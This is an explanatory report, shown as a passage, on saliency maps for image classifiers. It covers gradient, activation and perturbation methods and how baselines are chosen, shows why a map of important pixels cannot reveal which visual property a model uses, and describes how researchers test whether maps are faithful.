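# What saliency maps can and cannot explain about vision models

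## What is a saliency map, and how is it computed?

A saliency map is an overlay on an image that shows how much each part of the image mattered to a vision model's output. High-scoring parts usually appear in warm colours and the rest in cool ones, like a heatmap. People make these maps because the models are hard to interpret. A modern image classifier performs a long series of calculations with millions of learned numbers, and an engineer or a radiologist can learn very little from those numbers about why a particular photograph got its label.

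A classifier takes in an image $x$ as a list of numbers, the red, green and blue values of every pixel, and returns a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ it has learned. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, turns that list into 1,000 scores and predicts the class with the highest score. A final step called the softmax can convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Many methods use the scores from before that step, since a class's probability can go up merely because the scores of other classes go down, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) observe in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*.

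An attribution method scores each part of an input for its importance to one model output. The scores depend on both the image and the output chosen. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues made maps for several classes from one photograph of a domed building. The map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. Attribution methods differ mainly in how they define importance.

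### Gradient methods

One of the earliest methods starts from a case in which the answer is easy. Suppose the class score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, $S_c(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$. The weight $w_i$ would then measure how strongly the score depends on pixel $i$. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any given image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives of the score. Simonyan and colleagues used their size as the map:

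$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For a colour image, the method uses the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. This takes little computation because backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass.

This plain gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a pixel, which can be very different from the pixel's contribution to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a one-input model whose output equals the input $x$ until $x$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. Raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the curve is flat at $x = 2$, so the derivative there is 0 and the gradient attributes none of the increase to the input.

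Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's own value gives gradient times input, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c(x)/\partial x_i$. If the model is a weighted sum with no constant term, these products add up exactly to the score, which is the main argument for the method. But the product is still zero wherever the score is flat, as in the model above, where it is 2 × 0 = 0.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, does deal with them. The user picks a reference image $x'$, often an all-black one, and computes the gradient at many points on the straight line from $x'$ to $x$. With a black reference these points are a series of brighter and brighter copies of the photograph. The score of pixel $i$ is the average gradient along the line, times the distance the pixel travelled:

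$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the model with one input, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half. The average is 0.5, so the input's score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations bring the sum to within 5 per cent of that difference. The original paper also argued that this is the only method that meets a few reasonable requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims, and gives four sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class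 of attribution methods.

Gradient maps have another defect, visible at a glance, which is that they are full of speckle. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the derivatives at one pixel while they altered an image by an amount too small for a person to see. The derivatives swung widely, although the classification stayed correct throughout. Their remedy is to make $n$ copies of the image, add random noise $\epsilon_j$ to each, and average the resulting maps:

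$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They suggest noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. The evidence that the smoother map is also better is weak. With no true map to compare against, they inspected 200 images by eye and judged whether the highlights fell on the object. A map can pass that inspection and still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what drives the model's output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also point out that the average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a different model from the one being explained. That model's output at each image is the mean of the original model's outputs over noisy copies. If the user averages absolute values instead, the result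 is not the gradient of that model either.

For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues prefer to draw the map using the absolute values of the gradients, because a ball produces negative gradients if it is darker than its background and positive ones if it is lighter. They also cap the values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the map almost entirely black.

### Activation methods

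Researchers developed many of these methods for convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer slides small learned filters over the output of the layer before it, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Deeper layers detect more complex patterns. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) found corners and edges in the second layer of a network, and dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth. Activation methods build the saliency map from the feature maps of a late layer, usually the last convolutional one.

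Class activation mapping, or CAM, is the version that Zhou and colleagues introduced. It applies to networks with a simple ending: the network totals each final feature map $A^k$ over all positions, multiplies the total by a learned weight $w_k^c$, and adds up the results to get the class score. Swapping the order of the two sums splits the score by position:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

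The values $M_c(i,j)$ are the map. They account for the score exactly, but on a grid of only about 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches to the size of the image. On a 224-pixel photograph, each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide. Another drawback is that the network must end in the required layers. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the last layers of several well-known networks and retrain them, and in most cases classification performance dropped by 1 to 2 per cent.

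Grad-CAM drops this requirement by taking the weights from gradients. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, run the image through the network, compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell of the last convolutional feature maps, and average those derivatives over the $Z$ cells of each map. The average is the weight of that map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

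Grad-CAM uses the function ReLU to set negative values to zero, because cells with negative values probably belong to other classes. For a network that already has CAM's simple ending, the weights match CAM's up to a constant factor. For other networks, the cells of a Grad-CAM map no longer add up to the score. The grid is also still coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that such a map easily locates a cat but doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat".

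### Perturbation methods

Gradient and activation methods need white-box access, meaning the user must be able to compute derivatives through the model or read its internal layers. A company that sells a classifier as an online service typically offers only black-box access, where users submit images and receive scores. Perturbation methods work with either kind of access because they only alter the image and record how the output changes. All the altered images that a method samples or reasons about are called its perturbation set.

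Occlusion is the simplest of them. The user covers one region $R$ and subtracts the new score from the old one:

$$\phi_R = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } R \text{ covered})$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for "dog". Covering the dog's face with a grey patch lowers the score to 0.3, so the face gets a value of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on the map. Covering a piece of lawn leaves the score at 0.9, so the lawn gets 0. If covering a cat in the corner raises the score to 0.95, the cat gets −0.05 because it counted slightly against "dog". Repeating this at every position fills in the map. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs this way to find out whether their network used the object or its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" drop sharply, and when the square covered the face but not a nearby ball,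 the top prediction became "tennis ball".

Covering one region at a time gives misleading results when one region can substitute for another. For example, the score might stay at 0.9 as long as either of the dog's ears is visible and fall to 0.3 only when both are covered. Each ear would then be assigned an importance of 0, even though covering both lowers the score by 0.6. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, avoid this problem. They are calculated by uncovering the regions one by one in every possible order and averaging each region's contribution to the score, which gives 0.3 per ear in this example. Calculating them exactly for $d$ regions requires running the model on $2^d$ altered images, so practical versions such as SHAP use sampling or other shortcuts.

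LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also covers many regions at once. It divides the image into segments, hides random subsets of them, and fits a weighted sum to the scores that come back. Let $z_i$ be 1 if segment $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and let $x_z$ be the altered image. LIME looks for the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(S_c(x_z) - \beta_0 - \sum_i \beta_i z_i\Big)^2 + \Omega(\beta)$$

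The factor $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to altered images that resemble the original, and the penalty $\Omega(\beta)$ keeps the number of segments in the explanation small. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the score of segment $i$. Sarpong and Commey note that one choice of $\pi$, without the penalty, makes these coefficients equal to the Shapley values. LIME's usual choice does not, so two people who fit weighted sums to the same model can get different maps.

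RISE, from Petsiuk and colleagues (2018), in *RISE*, does without a fitted model. It draws a coarse random grid in which each cell is visible with probability $p$, enlarges the grid to the size of the image, shifts it a little at random, and multiplies the image by the result. After $N$ such masks $m^{(1)}, \dots, m^{(N)}$, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{n=1}^{N} S_c\big(x \odot m^{(n)}\big)\, m_i^{(n)}$$

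where $\odot$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a paper that puts many such methods into one framework, gives a plain reading of the formula: apart from the soft edges that the enlargement creates, a pixel's score is the model's average output over the masks that leave the pixel visible. Those soft edges also make the maps smooth and free of speckle, according to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors. Other perturbation methods use Sobol indices, which measure shares of the variance in the output, or verified bounds, which limit the output over a whole perturbation set.

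Methods that need only black-box access are slow, because every altered image requires another run of the model. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM is about ten times as efficient as methods that classify many altered images. But its maps differ from those made by occlusion, one of the slower methods. On 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.254. They considered this a good result because the older methods they tried reached only 0.168 to 0.220, but it is low for two procedures that are both supposed to find the important regions.

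### The baseline

A classifier that takes 150,528 numbers as input must receive all of them, so part of an image can be hidden only by replacing it with something else. Every perturbation method therefore needs a baseline, the value that replaces a hidden pixel. Black, grey, a blurred copy of the image and random noise are all common, and some methods fill the gap with content from a generative model. In the dog example, the 0.6 comes from replacing the face with a grey patch, and a blurred patch might have given 0.4. Integrated gradients also needs a baseline, as the start of its line. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM don't need one, and the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* sorts the methods by this difference.

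A calculation by Sarpong and Commey shows how much the scores can depend on the baseline. In it, a model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, so the output is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input a score of 0.5. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1. Both sets of scores are correct for their own baselines.

The first input scored 0 in that second case because it already had the baseline value. The same happens with occlusion, where painting a black region black leaves the image unchanged, so the difference in scores is zero. In integrated gradients, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. Gradient times input acts as though its baseline were zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that when zero stands for black, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier correctly recognises the ball. A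 zero can therefore mean either that the model didn't use a region or that the region had the baseline's colour. Running the method again with a different baseline helps to distinguish the two. RISE is an exception because its score is an average, not a difference. A pixel already at the baseline gets roughly the model's average output over all masks, which is seldom zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline for object recognition, reasoning that a black image contains no objects and gets a score near zero. Sarpong and Commey object that black pixels are themselves features of many images. Covering part of a photograph with any artificial baseline may also produce an image unlike anything in the model's training data, so part of the drop in score may come from that unfamiliarity and not from the loss of what was covered.

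### Human attention and practical uses

The saliency maps in this report describe models, but in the study of human vision the term often means a map of where people tend to look. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the two kinds, using a model that answers questions about pictures and existing records of where people looked to answer the same questions. Over 1,374 pairs of question and image, the rank correlation was 0.136, which is above chance but weak. Even a close match would not have shown that the maps were faithful, since a model can get its answer from places where no person would look. Saliency maps also differ from the attention weights inside a transformer, a type of network common in language and vision. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which quite different attention weights led to nearly the same predictions, so the weights alone do not show what an output depended on.

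People use saliency maps mostly to catch a model relying on the wrong evidence. They often suspect the background. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, for example, Sundararajan and colleagues found that integrated gradients also marked pixels on the leaf. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses, but its test accuracy was only 82 per cent. Grad-CAM maps centred on faces and hairstyles. The classifier was also mislabelling female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors, and a count of the training pictures showed that 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy was 90 per cent on a more balanced test set. The maps pointed to the face, but the researchers needed the errors and the count to identify gender as the problem.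 Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), found that maps were sufficient for spotting biases in simple settings like this one but ineffective in complex ones.

Saliency maps also have a use in medicine. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the eye. In their example, the high scores fell on lesions that a person could also see. The scores were positive around the edge of the lesion and negative inside, so the researchers concluded that the network relied on the lesion's boundary. A specialist could use such a map to check a borderline grade, though one example does not show how often the maps match the lesions.

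Debugging is harder when saliency methods disagree. *Saliency Maps* compares three of them on a photograph of a dog with a book, which a standard network had labelled "greyhound". The plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the book. Either the network was partly relying on the book or at least one of the maps was wrong, and we can't tell which from the maps alone.

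## Why does a map of important pixels not show what the model perceives?

Suppose all three methods had highlighted only the dog in the greyhound photograph. The evidence for "greyhound" would then lie on the dog, but an engineer still wouldn't know whether the network had responded to the narrow muzzle, the short coat or the colour of the fur. These properties involve many of the same pixels, and a saliency map has only one score for each pixel. The map therefore can't show the content of the evidence, meaning the visual property that the model responds to at a location.

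Two models can respond to different properties at the same place in an image. Their saliency maps will both have high scores there and can be identical, so someone who has only the map cannot tell which property the model uses. Better saliency methods do not solve this problem, because it remains even when both maps score the importance of every pixel correctly.

### Two models with one map

An image of four pixels is enough to show how this happens. Let 1 stand for white and 0 for black, and let the left column be white:

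$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Model A detects vertical stripes. It subtracts the right column from the left and halves the result. Model B measures brightness by adding up all four pixels and halving the sum:

$$A(x) = \frac{x_{11} + x_{21} - x_{12} - x_{22}}{2}, \qquad B(x) = \frac{x_{11} + x_{21} + x_{12} + x_{22}}{2}$$

Both models give this image a score of 1. With a black baseline, occluding either white pixel lowers both scores to 0.5, so each white pixel gets 0.5 on both maps. Occluding a pixel in the right column changes nothing, because it is black already. The map for either model is therefore

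$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Other methods produce the same map. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) rewrites the occlusion score of a single pixel as the pixel's value times the average derivative as that pixel alone goes from zero to its value. With a black baseline, gradient times input and integrated gradients also multiply the pixel's value by a derivative. In a weighted sum, the derivative for pixel $i$ is always its weight $w_i$, so all three methods give the pixel the score $w_i x_i$. Shapley values give the same score, since uncovering the pixel adds $w_i x_i$ regardless of the order in which pixels are uncovered. The weights in the right column are −0.5 in model A and 0.5 in model B, but each method multiplies them by pixel values of zero.

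The models are still different. If the white stripe is horizontal, with the top row white and the bottom row black, model A's score is 0 and model B's is 1. A person who took the map as a full description of each model would add 0.5 for each white pixel on the left, predict a score of 0.5, and be wrong about both.

The map is compatible with infinitely many models, because every weighted sum of the form $(x_{11} + x_{21})/2 + c\,x_{12} + d\,x_{22}$ produces it, whatever the values of $c$ and $d$. The map determines the weights of the two white pixels, so it rules out, for example, a model that ignores the bottom row. But it doesn't determine the weights of the other two pixels.

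### The limit on perturbation methods

Hiding pixels of this image with a black baseline can produce only four different images, because the right column is already black. Models A and B give the same scores on all four, which are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Any method that uses only those scores must therefore return the same map for both models. RISE, for instance, gives different values from occlusion, but they are also the same for A and B. If it shows each pixel independently half of the time, the left pixels get 0.75 and the right ones 0.5 for both models.

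In general, a perturbation method can't distinguish between two models that give the same outputs on its perturbation set. Taking more samples from that set or using a more sophisticated statistic doesn't help. The same limit applies to Sobol indices estimated from outputs on such a set.

A different baseline changes the perturbation set, and here it does separate the models:

| Method | Map for A (stripe) | Map for B (brightness) |
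|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black baseline | $\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ |
| Occlusion, white baseline | $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$ |
| Integrated gradients, inverted image as baseline | $\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$ |
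| Gradient with its sign | $\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$ |
| Absolute value of the gradient | $\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$ |

The inverted image is an example of what *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) calls the maximum distance baseline, the valid image farthest from the one being explained. Unlike a black baseline, it allows black pixels to receive a score. But an inverted image contains a great deal of information about the original, so it represents missing information poorly. The article also covers a blurred baseline, which favours fine detail, and random noise, which can match a pixel by chance and wrongly give it a low score. Averaging over many random baselines reduces this problem but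 still requires choosing a distribution to draw them from.

No choice of baseline removes the general limit. A method that tried all sixteen black-and-white versions of the four-pixel image would distinguish A from B, but not B from a model that squares each pixel before adding, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. On a grey image with every pixel at 0.5, model B scores 1 and the squaring model scores 0.5.

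Altering the image in more ways can still recover some of what the model perceives, if the designer knows which property to vary. On a photograph of a stop sign, ordinary RISE highlights the area around the word "STOP" but doesn't show whether its colour matters. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) introduces a version called MC-RISE, which produces separate maps for different colours. On the same sign, red around the edge contributed much more than the other colours. Testing whether the sign's eight-sided outline matters would require a different set of alterations.

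### The sign of the gradient

The plain gradient distinguishes model A from model B. It is the only method in the table that measures how the score would respond to brightening the black pixels without then multiplying the result by a difference from a baseline. In the right column, the gradient is negative for model A, because light there weakens the stripe, and positive for model B.

Taking absolute values removes this information and makes the two maps identical in every row of the table. Ancona and colleagues left the absolute gradient out of their comparison because it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Yet Simonyan and colleagues and Smilkov and colleagues use absolute values for photographs.

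Drawing the map can also discard colour information that the method has computed. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* follows the common convention of drawing each pixel's score as the absolute value of the sum over its red, green and blue channels. If red counts 0.4 for the class, blue counts 0.4 against it and green counts zero, the pixel appears to have no importance. This is easy to fix by keeping the channels separate and preserving their signs.

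*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that recognises an animal by the shape of its ears. A map that highlights the ears doesn't show whether the model needs them to be pointed or round, or broad or narrow at the base. The signed gradient doesn't show this either, because it only shows how the score would respond to making individual pixels slightly brighter or darker, and ear shape depends on many pixels together.

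### The complaint in the literature

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that knowing "where the network is looking" leaves open what it does with that part of the image. The paper shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so they explain the husky label no better than the flute label. Rudin adds that researchers usually show only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem. A reader sees the dog highlighted and concludes that the network recognised it for good reasons, though the map might have looked the same if the network had been wrong.

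The husky and flute example compares two outputs of one model, and maps for different classes are not always alike. Zhou and colleagues got clearly different maps for "dome" and "palace". Comparing maps across classes is still an easy and useful precaution, because a map that stays the same for an absurd class can't be good evidence about the correct one.

Rudin concedes that saliency maps can show which parts of an image a classifier does not use. But a score of 0 does not prove that a pixel is unused. In the stripe and brightness example, the two black pixels score 0 even though model A depends on their being dark.

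*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) divides explanation into a "where" question and a "what" question. It shows three faces that a model sorted into the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60. The maps highlight almost the same area in all three, centred on the eyes. According to the paper's analysis of the network's internal channels, the predictions differed because of what the model detected there: large irises and round eyes in the youngest face, more visible eye whites and eyebrows in the middle one, and wrinkles and tear sacs in the oldest.

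In another example from Achtibat and colleagues, a network identifies a bird called the Northern Flicker. The map is hottest on the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but it doesn't show whether colour or shape mattered. In their channel analysis, they attributed the largest contribution to a dotted texture, which they located mostly on the bird's body. A property spread over many pixels can matter a lot in total without producing the brightest spot, so the hottest region can be misleading even about where the most important evidence is. They named the channels "dots" and "red spot" after looking at sample images, and they acknowledge that the names are subjective.

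An ordinary map also loses information by adding together the contributions of different properties. If a network uses both fur and eyes, the total at a pixel doesn't show how many properties contributed to it, or whether one of them counted against the class. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that attribution methods don't break a model's internal activations into features that a researcher can follow from one image or class to another. Concept-based methods try to do this.

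Fel's thesis considers two possible reasons why saliency maps fail to help people. The maps don't show what the model perceives at the important pixels, and the models may use strategies so unlike human ones that people can't make sense of them. Both reasons could apply. But even if a model were trained to use human strategies, its maps would still give only one score per pixel, and people would have to guess what the model perceives from their own habits of seeing.

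### The impossibility theorems

The four-pixel example shows that two models can share a map. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves a more general result for every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, or from the average output if there are many baselines. It is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores.

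They prove that a user who relies on such scores to infer how the model would behave if the input changed can do no better than random guessing. The proof assumes only that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

The reason is visible with a single pixel. Let the pixel be mid-grey, with a value of 0.5, and let the baseline be black. Model P's output is twice the pixel value, so it rises steadily from 0 to 1 and would continue to rise if the pixel became brighter. Model Q's output climbs to 2 when the pixel value is 0.25 and then falls, reaching 1 at 0.5:

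$$P(t) = 2t, \qquad Q(t) = 8\max(t, 0) - 12\max(t - 0.25,\, 0)$$

Models P and Q each take a single pixel as input, and a network with two hidden units can compute Q. A complete attribution method must credit that pixel with the whole difference between the output at 0.5 and the output at 0, which is 1 for both models. But if the pixel brightens to 0.75, P's output rises to 1.5 and Q's drops to 0.

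The score is the same for P and Q, so any rule the user applies to it will answer "the output will rise" with the same probability $q$ in both cases. The rule is right about P with probability $q$ and right about Q with probability $1 - q$. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the map and tossed a coin. Linearity extends the problem to images with many pixels, because a model can be a sum of functions that each depend on one pixel.

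Sarpong and Commey recommend comparing attribution methods by axioms such as completeness, because an axiom that holds for a method holds on every dataset. That is a fair reason to use axioms for classification. But the single-pixel example shows that completeness also causes the problem, because it ties the score to the total change in the model's output from the baseline, and the model could behave in almost any way near the image and still produce that total.

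The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Its value is 2 for model P and −4 for model Q, which correctly predicts how slightly brightening the pixel changes each model's output. The gradient doesn't show how far that prediction holds, because a model whose output bends just beyond the current pixel value would have the same gradient but soon behave differently.

The theorem guarantees only that a rich class contains some models on which the user will fail, and a network trained on photographs might not be one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, and the methods performed close to chance on image data. They recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For A and B, a single query with the horizontal stripe would be enough. For a photograph, someone must first think of the right alteration,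 and a map may help by suggesting where to make it.

Later work has mostly extended the negative results. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what a user can rule out after receiving an explanation. They start with all the models the user considers possible that make the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also produce the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of other inputs than the starting set could.

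By this standard, gradients are informative when the user knows that the model is a weighted sum. They become completely uninformative if the model may also have wiggles, however small, because a wiggle can give the model any gradient at one point while leaving its predictions elsewhere almost unchanged. Limiting the model's steepness doesn't prevent this, but gradients become informative again if there is also a known limit on how fast they can change. Günther and colleagues find a similar divide for SHAP, which is informative for decision trees of limited depth and uninformative for trees of any depth. In the uninformative cases, no finite number of explanations helps.

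Saliency maps can support conclusions about a model's behaviour only when combined with outside knowledge that the model is simple or smooth enough. The question is still open for images, since Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data. They note that networks trained to resist small perturbations often have more readable gradients than ordinary networks, which fits the theory. Their standard is also strict, because it counts only models that the user can rule out with certainty. They leave arguments from probability to future work. They reject the conclusion that explanations are useless and consider them reasonable aids for debugging and exploration.

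A map can also be informative without revealing what the model perceives. If a user knew that the four-pixel model was a weighted sum, the map shared by A and B would count as informative, because it would rule out every model with different weights on the left. But the user still couldn't tell whether the model was a stripe detector or a brightness meter.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result about models with correlated inputs, such as neighbouring pixels in a photograph. Training can produce two equally accurate models that rely on different members of a correlated pair. A faithful ranking must place the member a model relies on above the other, so the order differs between the two models, while a stable ranking must keep the same order for both. So no method can rank every feature both faithfully and stably. The proof checker Lean has verified the four-line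 proof. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem would apply even if there were only one trained model to explain, because it concerns uncertainty about how that model behaves on other inputs.

### When location is enough

This limitation matters little when the competing explanations involve different parts of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves on photographs in which snow in the background distinguished the two. An engineer might suspect that such a classifier relies on the snow rather than the animal. The snow and the animal occupy different pixels, so a faithful map supports the suspicion if nearly all the high scores are on the background, and counts against it if they are on the animal. The engineer doesn't need to know whether the model responds to the snow's whiteness or its smooth texture, because either would be a reason to collect new training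 photographs.

The same reasoning works for a hospital's name printed in the corner of an X-ray, or for a photographer's watermark. In each case the user has a short list of hypotheses and can infer what the model is using from what they know is in that part of the image, such as a corner that contains only the hospital's name. The user can also check the conclusion directly by covering the corner on many images and counting how many predictions change.

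Showing where the important pixels are is much less useful when every hypothesis concerns the same region. Colin and colleagues found this in their user experiment, where maps helped people predict the outputs of a husky and wolf classifier but not those of a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Highlights on a fox's face are compatible with a model that uses muzzle length, ear size or fur colour. To tell which, an engineer would have to change one property and keep the others fixed, for example by recolouring the fur without altering its outline, and then run the model again.

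## How can one test whether a map reflects the model?

An engineer who blames the snow for a "wolf" label is assuming that the saliency map's high scores mark the pixels the model used. Nobody can check this against a known answer, because people use maps when they don't already know which pixels matter. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, which often give conflicting results about which maps are good.

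### Comparison with a human-drawn region

In the pointing game, a person marks the object in each image, usually with a box, and the map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel falls inside. Intersection over union (IoU) uses more of the map. The tester keeps the top-scoring pixels, for example as many as the marked region contains, and divides the area where they overlap the marked region by the total area the two cover.

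Both scores depend on the assumption that the model's evidence lies in the marked region. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, imagine a model that recognises a baseball bat by the hitter and the glove. A faithful map of that model would highlight the hitter and the glove and fail the pointing game, while a map that ignored the model and always highlighted the bat would pass. A low score can therefore mean either that the map is wrong or that the model uses the wrong evidence. This is a serious defect, because people want maps largely to catch models that use the wrong evidence.

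The problem also occurs with real chest X-rays. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used eight methods to make maps for networks that detect pneumonia and pneumothorax, which is air around a collapsed lung. They compared the maps with expert annotations, using a precision-recall score that reaches 1 when every pixel inside the marked region ranks above every pixel outside it. The best method was XRAI, which sums integrated gradients over image segments. It scored 0.224 for pneumothorax and 0.519 for pneumonia, while networks trained specifically to find the abnormal region scored 0.404 and 0.596.

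Arun and colleagues also averaged all the marked regions in the training and validation data into a single mask and used it as the map for every patient. It scored 0.142 and 0.465. On pneumonia only XRAI beat it, and on pneumothorax it matched or beat every other method too. The mask contains no information about the patient or the network, so a map can score fairly well just because disease tends to appear in the same part of an X-ray.

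Although XRAI matched the experts best, it failed a test of whether its maps depended on what the network had learned. When the researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, XRAI's maps still resembled the originals more than maps of two different patients usually resemble each other. XRAI was among the methods least sensitive to this change.

Another study, led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten conditions. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that the maps were consistently worse at locating disease. According to The Decoder's *Clinical AI*, the team suspects that low resolution is part of the cause, since software stretches a 14 by 14 heatmap over an X-ray of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Each cell then covers a square roughly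 143 pixels wide, which is too coarse to outline a small lesion however faithful the map is.

Later work supports that suspicion. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) combined maps from layers of different resolution, which raised the pointing-game score by 21 points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest. They acknowledge that annotated regions are only a proxy, because a map can be well localised without being faithful, and vice versa. The radiologist comparison is a good reason not to use these maps to show a doctor where a lesion is, but it can't show whether the maps misrepresented the networks or the networks used evidence outside the lesions.

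### Deletion and insertion

Deletion needs no human annotation. The tester replaces pixels with a baseline, starting with those the map scores highest, and records the model's confidence in the class along the way. If $x_{-t}$ is the image without its top-scoring fraction $t$ of pixels, and $p_c$ is the probability of the class, the score is the area under the curve:

$$\mathrm{Del} = \int_0^1 p_c(x_{-t})\, dt$$

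A low deletion score is good, because removing the most important pixels first should make the model's confidence drop sharply early on. Insertion restores pixels to an empty image in the same order, so a high score is good.

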